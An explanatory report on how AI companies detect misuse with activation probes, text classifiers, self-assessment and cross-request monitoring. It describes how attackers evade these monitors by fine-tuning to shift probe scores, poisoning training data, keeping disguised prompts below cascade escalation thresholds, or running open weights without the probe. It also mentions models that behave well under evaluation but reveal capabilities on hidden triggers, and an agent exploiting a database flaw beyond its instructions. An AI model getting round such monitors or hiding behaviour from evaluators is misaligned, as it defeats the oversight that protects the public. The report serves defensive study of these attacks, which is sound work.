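Delaying a ban can hide which query triggered it. Chen and colleagues suggested banning a user a random number of queries after detection. An attacker who is banned at once knows that the last query was the cause, but if the ban can come up to 50 queries later, any of the last 50 or so could be responsible. The drawback is that the attacker can keep working until the ban.

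Hiding verdicts makes things worse for honest users whom the detector wrongly flags. After a visible refusal, they can rephrase the question, complain or look elsewhere, but they won't know to do so if the flag is hidden. The company also loses complaints that would help it find false positives. If it quietly gives flagged users weaker answers, a security engineer might rely on an incomplete one without realising it.

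Wrong flags also accumulate. If a system wrongly flags 0.05% of requests at random, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 39% chance of at least one flag. The risk is higher for people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, so a company that suspends accounts after a few flags the user never saw will tend to suspend its security and biology customers first. It can limit the damage by having a person review the flagged exchanges before any suspension, then telling the user and allowing an appeal. A notice that doesn't identify the flagged messages gives an attacker little help, but an honest user will find it harder to explain those messages.

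## What changes when the attacker can fine-tune the monitored model?

Limiting queries and hiding verdicts from the attacker protect a detector that the attacker can't alter. But a customer who can fine-tune the monitored language model can change the activations that the probe reads. Spammers had no such access, so the nearest precedent is when they poisoned the mail that filters learn from. A company that hosts the fine-tuned model can still screen the customer's data, test the model and refit the probe, though each of these measures has known gaps. If attackers can download the weights, they can run the model without the monitor.

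### Fixed weights, changing features

A linear probe fitted to the original model gives a prompt the score w·x + b. After fine-tuning, the same prompt produces different activations, x′, while w and b stay as they were. The score therefore changes by

change in score = w·(x′ − x)

An attacker who can fine-tune the monitored model can change the activations a prompt produces without rewriting the prompt, whereas an attacker limited to evasion has to rewrite it. If a harmful prompt used to score 1.5 above the probe's threshold and fine-tuning lowers its score by 2, the old probe no longer flags it. Published experiments have found that training can make a probe worse at detecting a behaviour that the model still has.

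Fine-tuning may also reduce the loss in answer quality that comes with disguising a prompt, because the model itself adapts. *DataShield* (2026) cites earlier work in which malicious fine-tuning bypassed a model's safety training without harming its general reasoning. That work was about refusals, so it doesn't show how much answer quality an attacker would lose by defeating a probe.

Most customers who fine-tune a model aren't trying to evade its monitor, and probes seem to largely keep working after ordinary fine-tuning. Tsatsos found this for chat and reasoning models made from the same original model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports a similar result for models fine-tuned to conceal one of five concepts. Linear probes trained on one version could still identify the concept in versions trained under a different protocol. But neither study fine-tuned models to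 defeat the probes.

### The spam poisoning record

By 2006, people in the spam-filtering business disagreed about whether poisoning worked. Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, written for the trade journal *Virus Bulletin*, and noticed that opinions followed commercial interests. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter claimed that poisoning worked, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter claimed it had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had an interest, as a developer of the Bayesian filter POPFile.

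The review covered attempts to get spam delivered and attempts to make a filter block legitimate mail. The clearest evidence for the second kind came from researchers at Dalhousie University, who in 2004 added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack on a filter that retrained itself on its own verdicts. The attack needed 341,700 extra spam messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered, and it made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Regularly deleting rare words from the filter's database, or not training on every message, would have stopped the attack. The review concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

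Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that an attack could take far fewer messages. They studied SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, and assumed that an organisation regularly retrained it on incoming mail. The simulated attacker sent spam containing many words common in legitimate mail. The organisation would correctly label these emails as spam, so the filter learned to treat those words as suspicious.

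SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the word has appeared only in spam:

word score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

In this invented example, an attacker adds 100 emails containing all three words to a set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. The example leaves out a step in which SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value.

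| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Less common | 50 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Rare | 2 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

Attack emails change the scores of rare words most, because the filter has little other evidence about them. Most words are rare, so a few attack emails can do a lot of damage. In an experiment by Nelson and colleagues, 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000 messages, or 1%, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that error rate. However, a simple length check might have caught the attack emails. When they made up 2% of messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

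In a narrower attack, the attacker tried to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack emails and correct guesses for 30% of the words in each target message, the attacker changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

### Rejecting harmful training messages

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message before training on it, a defence they called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their errors on 50 further messages. It repeats this with five random samples and rejects the new message if it clearly makes the filter worse. Because the training sets are so small, a single bad message has a large effect.

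This caught every email in the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a cut-off between these values separated the two groups. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) described already doing something like this by intuition when training the filter by hand.

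RONI could not detect the narrow attack, because those emails affected a message that had not yet arrived and barely changed performance on the test messages. The researchers also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after an attack. The filter then never marked legitimate mail as spam, but even with 1% poisoned messages it marked almost all spam as "unsure". A new threshold can correct for a shift shared by all scores, but it can't separate spam from legitimate mail once their scores overlap.

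### How fine-tuning differs from poisoning

*SafeTuneBed* (2025) compares harmful fine-tuning with classic data poisoning, because in both cases the harmful examples are hard to pick out and they overwrite what the system learned before. The comparison fits a probe less well, because fine-tuning the monitored model doesn't change the probe's weights, whereas poisoned mail gave SpamBayes bad weights.

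The contamination rates don't carry over either, because a spammer's messages were a small part of an organisation's mail, whereas a customer can choose the entire fine-tuning dataset. The SpamBayes attacks also caused false positives, which users notice when their mail goes missing, while someone fine-tuning a model for misuse wants false negatives, which are harder to notice.

The provider of a hosted model has advantages that a mail administrator lacked. *Surgery* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload data, the provider trains the model, and the trained model stays on the provider's computers, where customers use it remotely. *Antibody* (2026) likewise assumes that the provider fully controls training. The provider can therefore examine the whole dataset before training and compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

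### Screening the training data

Microsoft checks customers' data before training begins. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for the GPT-4o generation of models, the job fails if the data contains violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm material above a set severity. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft tells them which categories caused the failure, which helps honest customers correct their data but also gives feedback to dishonest ones.

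Content checks of this kind look for material that is harmful in itself. DataShield is closer to RONI because it estimates how much each example would change the model. It projects the example onto a direction in the model's internal representation associated with compliance, a calculation of the same form as a linear probe's score. The projection avoids retraining a language model for every example, which would be far too slow. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a whole dataset would change a model's behaviour and tests whether that prediction helps a classifier choose which rows to remove.

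*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, provides the main evidence against relying on screening. It found that harmful training data can pass a screen similar to the company's own. RONI's failure against the narrow attack suggests that a screen can also miss effects it doesn't measure. A screen that measures an example's effect on refusals could miss its effect on a probe, so a provider that depends on probes would have to test for that separately.

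Screening also appears to block harmless data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complained that the company had rejected, without explanation, training files they considered clean. One objected that a dataset could be blocked a month after the work of preparing it. These complaints rely on customers' own descriptions of their data, so they don't show how often the screening is wrong.

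### Testing the tuned model

Providers also test the fine-tuned model before letting anyone use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 test categories, including harassment, self-harm instructions and advice on committing illegal acts. Each has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and withholds it if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate.

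Such tests can catch harm that no single training example reveals, since they examine what the model learned from all of them. But *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a model may behave well under evaluation and show dangerous capabilities only in conditions known to the attacker. If such a condition occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it. If it never occurs in the kinds of prompts the provider tests, running more of them won't help.

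The tests can also fail a harmless model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on the same forum, a customer wrote that a dataset and settings that had passed earlier now produced a failing model. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from recurring.

Neither company's list has a category specifically for cyberattacks or weapons, the main subjects of deployed probes, though OpenAI's category for illegal acts could include both. The companies also don't describe checking whether a probe still works on the tuned model. A model could pass every test of its answers even if its probe had become unreliable, because the probe measures the model's activations, not its answers.

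### Refitting or revalidating the probe

A provider can check the probe directly by running labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the tuned model and seeing whether the old probe still separates them. Measuring how far the activations have moved cannot replace this test. In the models that Tsatsos studied, fine-tuning rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts, but the angle of rotation did not predict the change in the probe's accuracy. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. A probe may therefore stay accurate after a large movement but fail after a small one in the wrong direction.

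Fine-tuning can change which prompts a probe catches without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose the probe catches 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts on both the original and the tuned model, but now misses 40 that it used to catch and catches 40 that it used to miss. Eighty verdicts have changed, and the 40 new misses might all concern the same subject. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example. It examined changes in batch size and numerical precision, which alter activations very slightly, and found that overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. Fewer than one verdict in a thousand changed when the probe read the prompt, so a much higher rate after fine-tuning would be unlikely to come from numerical noise alone.

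If the old probe has deteriorated, the provider can fit a new one to the tuned model's activations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared old and refitted probes on 30 models fine-tuned to adopt different personas. The refitted probes were about 96% accurate in cross-validation, like the originals. Fine-tuning shifted the average score by 0.32, and switching from the old probe to the new one shifted it by 0.40. The two probes responded similarly to fine-tuning, which suggests that it had mostly preserved the relevant direction. But since switching probes shifted the scores more than fine-tuning did, a provider that refits a probe can't keep the old threshold.

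A few hundred prompts can be enough to fit a probe, but setting a new threshold may take far more. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless prompts would produce only about ten false alarms, and that count is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The prompts also need to resemble the customer's traffic. When Tsatsos set thresholds to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. A provider with thousands of customers would have to repeat this work for every tuned model, although much of it could be automated.

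Experiments described earlier found that refitting a probe can help even when training has made the old one useless. But the provider needs examples that bring out the harmful behaviour. If the behaviour appears only in conditions the provider doesn't know about, the new probe won't learn to detect it, and tests of the model's answers will miss it too.

### A classifier the customer can't alter

A provider can also use a separate classifier that reads the text of prompts and answers. Fine-tuning the monitored model doesn't change how this classifier computes its features, so the attacker has to evade it by changing the text it reads. The classifier still has to recognise the misuse from that text. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* counts moderation during use among the "point-wise" defences, which judge one item at a time and can miss harm that no single item reveals.

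The separation protects the provider only if the customer also can't weaken the classifier by other means. Microsoft filters both prompts and answers on its Azure OpenAI service by default, but describes all of these safety policies as configurable. Its tests of fine-tuned models instead use fixed thresholds that don't depend on the customer's filter settings.

The provider could also run each exchange through the untouched original model and apply the original probe to its activations. The customer's training could not then affect the probe's inputs, but running a second large model for every exchange would cancel the savings that make probes attractive.

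### Hosted models and downloadable weights

The most direct protection is to stop offering fine-tuning. In January 2024, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as offering customers fine-tuning or planning to. OpenAI is now withdrawing its self-serve version. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and those that had not recently run a tuned model lost access in July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

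OpenAI doesn't present the withdrawal as a safety measure. It may make little difference to probes, because OpenAI's guide offers supervised fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 models, whereas the activation classifiers the company has described are on the newer GPT-5.6 models.

Customers can still fine-tune models whose weights are public. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a service that lets customers train open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi and own the resulting models. Customers write the training procedure, and Together runs the hardware. A hosting company like this could screen data or monitor use on its own machines, but it can't supervise a model that the customer runs elsewhere.

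An attacker who downloads the weights can run the model without the probe, so they don't need fine-tuning to evade it. The probe is a separate calculation on the model's activations, and leaving it out doesn't change the model's answers. Refitting the probe or hiding its threshold doesn't stop this. Safety measures for open-weight models therefore have to be in the weights, where further training may undo them, or come before release, when the developer decides what the model learns and whether to publish it.

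Probes can still be useful on a downloadable model when the organisation running it wants them and only its users might misuse it. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who uses an open model on a network with no outside connection. Scale trained NVIDIA's Nemotron models to handle dangerous requests more safely, and the agency could add a probe as well. Like the user of a hosted chatbot, the analyst could send prompts but could not retrain the model or remove the probe, because the agency controls the computers.

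## How well do probes hold up when combined with other defences?

Companies that host their own models usually combine a probe with text classifiers, the model's own judgement of a conversation, and monitoring across many requests. These combinations have done well in tests. In Anthropic's test of a system that includes a probe, paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious jailbreak. But experts broke that system's predecessor, and in Google's tests a probe missed many disguised requests that a language model caught.

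### Evidence beyond the content

Mail providers have long used evidence that doesn't depend on a message's wording. A mail server can check whether the sending computer has a history of sending spam, and can use authentication records to check whether the owner of the domain in the sender's address authorised that computer to send its mail. A spammer who pads a message with words common in legitimate mail therefore still needs a computer with a clean record. Antivirus programs likewise monitor what a program does when it runs, as well as scanning its file, so malware that passes the scan can still be detected when it does something harmful.

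Several simple checks can stop many attackers, because most attackers don't use the methods that researchers study. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) used three case studies and other evidence from industry to argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They found that security staff therefore gave low priority to defences against more mathematical attacks.

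For language models, the best evidence about real attackers comes from AI companies' own investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and sellers of commercial spyware. The most sophisticated kept testing the company's safeguards and trying to get around them.

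These attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the more capable Fable or Mythos models was illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers without permission. Fable's safeguards, which include a probe, may have stopped or deterred other attackers. But Fable 5 came out only in June, and Anthropic could describe only the operations it had detected.

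### Anthropic's cascade

In the cascade that Anthropic described in January 2026, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that reads the text. This classifier is a copy of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained further for the task. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

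Suppose, using invented thresholds, the probe escalates any exchange scoring above −2 and the system blocks the answer if the final score is above 0. If a harmless chemistry question scores +1 on the probe and −2 on the classifier, its final score is −0.35 and the answer goes through. If a disguised weapons question scores −1 on the probe and +3 on the classifier, its final score is 0.80 and the system blocks the answer. But if the disguise lowers the probe's score to −3, the exchange never reaches the classifier. A cascade therefore misses every attack that its first stage fails to escalate, however good the second stage is.

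The developers can reduce this risk by setting a low escalation threshold. Cunningham and colleagues measured a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and the low threshold is why the probe escalated about 5.5% of it while the whole system flagged only 0.05%.

They then offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get past the safeguards. Each tester tried to find a single jailbreak that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Graders again required at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five questions, and as universal if it worked on all eight.

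The table compares this system with three earlier ones that had no probe. Computation is relative to the oldest system's safeguards.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computation | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
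| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest gain. The probe replaced a first-stage language model that had accounted for about 77% of the earlier cascade's computation. This agrees with an earlier Anthropic study, in which a cascade that began with a moving-average probe used less than a tenth of the computation of the full classifier and performed about as well.

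The gain in robustness is much less certain. The system with a probe had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, at about 0.5 per 100,000 attempts, compared with 0.9 for the cascade without one and 1.9 for the oldest system. These rates are based on very few successful jailbreaks. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, that chance would be about 48%. The results are therefore consistent with the probe adding no robustness to the cascade.

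The tests also differed in other ways. The four systems guarded three different Claude models. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced half of the questions and moved more of the reward money to universal jailbreaks. It also began giving testers practice questions with the grading criteria, which should have made their work easier.

The researchers estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on the newest system and that the one successful attack took 30 hours to find. The testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so they probably automated many of them. They could also keep going after thousands of refusals, whereas an ordinary user would risk losing their account. But a state-sponsored group might be willing to put in far more than $35,000 worth of effort.

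### Tests by outside experts

The absence of a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme doesn't mean that none exists. The programme's participants found none for the cascade without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nothing published shows how the same experts would have fared against the newer system, so it may also have a universal jailbreak that the participants missed.

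Government testers from the American and British AI security institutes have also broken Anthropic's safeguards, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. They found that hidden instructions could get past some early classifiers, and Anthropic patched these flaws. They also developed a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's standard detection methods missed. The company responded by changing the design of its safeguards instead of just blocking that jailbreak.

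Both institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the January 2026 system. Cunningham and colleagues thank them but give no separate results, so the published figures for the finished system come from the company that built it.

Those figures cover only weapons questions. Cyber misuse is harder to define because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic's *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework* explains that Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly harmless, and that the company doesn't intend to block them all. A low rate of successful jailbreaks on weapons questions is weak evidence about how well a system makes these finer distinctions.

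Even good classifiers don't help where they aren't running. During testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs could have the same effect as a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a much larger gap, in which Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on conversations between its contractors and its models for 11 months, until April 2026.

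### Why it helps to make different mistakes

Adding a second classifier helps most when it catches the attacks that the first one misses. Suppose that two classifiers each give disguised harmful requests a score that averages 2 points above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, each classifier alone misses about 16% of the requests. The average of the two scores is also 2 points above the threshold on typical requests, but it varies less:

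standard deviation of the average = 2 × √((1 + r) / 2)

Here r is the correlation between the two scores. If r = 1, the classifiers make identical mistakes and the average still misses 16%. If r = 0.5, it misses about 12%, and if r = 0, about 8%.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similar their classifiers were by comparing how they ranked the same jailbreak attempts, from least to most suspicious. The Spearman rank correlation is

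1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of attempts and d is the difference between the two ranks of each attempt. Suppose one classifier ranks five attempts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If a second ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the correlation is 0.8. If a third ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, its correlation with the first is only 0.3, so it has more to add.

The researchers compared a probe with two text classifiers of different sizes. The classifiers agreed with each other more closely than the probe agreed with the larger one, even though Anthropic had trained all three on similar data. This suggests that the activations contain information that a text classifier doesn't use, or the reverse.

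The results from combining detectors fit this explanation. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier reduced successful attacks substantially, while averaging the scores of the two text classifiers reduced them only modestly. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the same attacks they reported results on, which slightly favours the combinations. This probably made little difference, since equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

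A rank correlation describes only the attacks it was computed on. The people who wrote these attacks weren't trying to evade the probe and the text classifier together, and someone who was might find prompts that get past both. Anthropic argues that this would be difficult, because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking it into a bad answer.

However, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* that tuning an attack with full knowledge of a prompt-injection probe cut the share of attacks the probe caught from 100% to 48%, while the share caught by a separate text classifier fell only from 62.5% to 60%. An attacker who can see a probe's weights may therefore defeat it without defeating the text classifier beside it. The classifier can still help if it reads every exchange, but in a cascade it can help only if the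 probe's score stays high enough for escalation.

### Google's cascade

Kramár and colleagues at Google tested a cascade in which a language model classifies only the inputs for which the probe's result is uncertain. The system never averages the two detectors' scores, and both detectors read only the user's input.

The probe and the language model had different weaknesses here too. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed on its own. The "known jailbreaks" were made by applying a list of published disguises to harmful cyber requests. For the automated red-team prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new disguise for each request, and another automated check confirmed that the model's answer was harmful.

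| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red-team prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe (attention, rolling windows) | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Linear probe, mean | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a classifier | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The selected probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on known jailbreaks but missed twice as many of the automated red-team prompts. The linear probe with a moving average missed the fewest red-team prompts, but it also flagged three quarters of harmless security conversations.

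A cascade that referred less than 10% of prompts from the selected probe to Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone. One such cascade had about a fiftieth of Flash's inference cost. Referring more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, presumably because Flash then overturned too many of the probe's correct verdicts. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, and the researchers found the best settings on the same test data they used to report the results.

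The overall error is also a poor measure of performance against determined attackers, because it is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. A cascade can lower this average by raising fewer false alarms while still missing many disguised requests.

The probe missed 42.46% of the red-team prompts, and how many of those Flash could catch depends on how the probe scored them. If they all scored close to the threshold, the cascade would refer them to Flash, and if Flash missed them at its usual rate of 20.65%, only about 9% of all red-team prompts would get through. But if they all scored very low, the cascade would refer none of them to Flash, and all 42.46% would get through.

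In the "adaptive red teaming" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each prompt in a single attempt, without adapting it to the probe. An earlier, more complicated version that learned from failed attempts was not significantly more successful. A person with more time and skill might do better than either. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They cite other work arguing that reducing it is extremely hard and may be impossible.

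### Asking the model about its own conversation

A developer can also ask the monitored model whether a conversation was harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it was and whether Claude refused. It also assigns the conversation a priority for human review and adds a one-sentence explanation.

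Like a probe, this takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and still has the intermediate results in memory. It only needs to process the instruction and write a few words, whereas a separate language model would have to read the whole conversation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. They also count it as a false positive when self-assessment correctly flagged a conversation that the stronger classifier wrongly passed.

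Because misuse is rare, a false positive rate of 1% would make most flags wrong, so a flag alone can't justify blocking an answer. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine further, especially since each flag comes with a priority. Self-assessment happens after the answer, so it can't replace a probe that interrupts an answer in progress.

Self-assessment may be most useful for finding attacks that nobody has trained a classifier to detect. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers. This partly addresses the problem with retraining, since a company has to notice the attacks its detectors miss before it can retrain them. Zhang and colleagues also expect self-assessment to improve automatically as models improve,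 whereas developers have to train a new probe for each unrelated model.

*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that when a model assesses its own conversation, a prompt that has persuaded it to cooperate may also affect its judgement. A small external classifier may understand less of the conversation, but the attacker hasn't already manipulated it. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model's arguments can't override.

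A jailbreak that gets a model to answer a harmful request may also defeat the model's self-assessment, but it won't necessarily. Language models sometimes answer requests that they would correctly label as harmful if asked. Asking separately afterwards can therefore reveal a judgement that didn't affect the answer. Anthropic has found misuse this way, which shows that the method can work in practice, but not how often it would work against a prompt written to influence both the answer and the self-assessment.

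Self-assessment and a probe also both depend on the monitored model, so a customer who fine-tunes that model could weaken both at once.

### Monitoring across requests

All the defences described so far examine one exchange or one conversation at a time. This is enough to stop someone who asks a model for a dangerous recipe, but it works less well against an operation in which each request looks like ordinary work.

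Anthropic has recently investigated operations of this kind, including one that targeted about 50 organisations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). In that operation, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next. Attackers also use stolen accounts. A thief with a company's access key can send requests that each look normal, so the theft shows up only as a change in behaviour over time (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*).

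Combining weak evidence from many requests can reveal such an attack. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. After an account sends one such request, the odds that it belongs to an attacker are still only about 2 in 100,000. After 20 such requests, they are 2²⁰ / 100,000, or about 10 to 1. A naive Bayes spam filter makes the same calculation with words.

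It also has the same flaw of treating each piece of evidence as independent. A security consultant hired to test a company's defences might send 20 suspicious requests in a morning. Once the first few have shown what the consultant's job is, the rest add very little evidence of an attack. A monitor that multiplied the odds with each request would wrongly flag many such people.

Monitoring across requests requires storing them, but many businesses have contracts under which the AI company keeps no record of their conversations. Anthropic introduced a 30-day data retention rule for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company needed to compare activity across sessions and accounts, but that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept.

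Anthropic's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities, or the use of stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a report for the customer's security team. According to Pogorelec, the report contains none of the prompts or answers.

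The system can also detect an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. A probe trained to recognise malicious requests could miss this, because the user may have asked for something harmless.

Anthropic has not published detection or false positive rates for the new system, so its effectiveness is unknown. The system reports suspicious activity to the customer's organisation. A bank's security team, for example, is well placed to investigate a stolen key or a dishonest employee, and can check whether the activity was part of an authorised test. But if the people running the organisation are misusing the model, a report to them will do little to stop it.

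The privacy rules also limit what Anthropic can learn from the attacks. Its staff can't read the conversations, and the company doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. When the system catches misuse that a probe missed, the customer can act on it, but Anthropic has to find similar examples elsewhere or write its own for the probe's training data.
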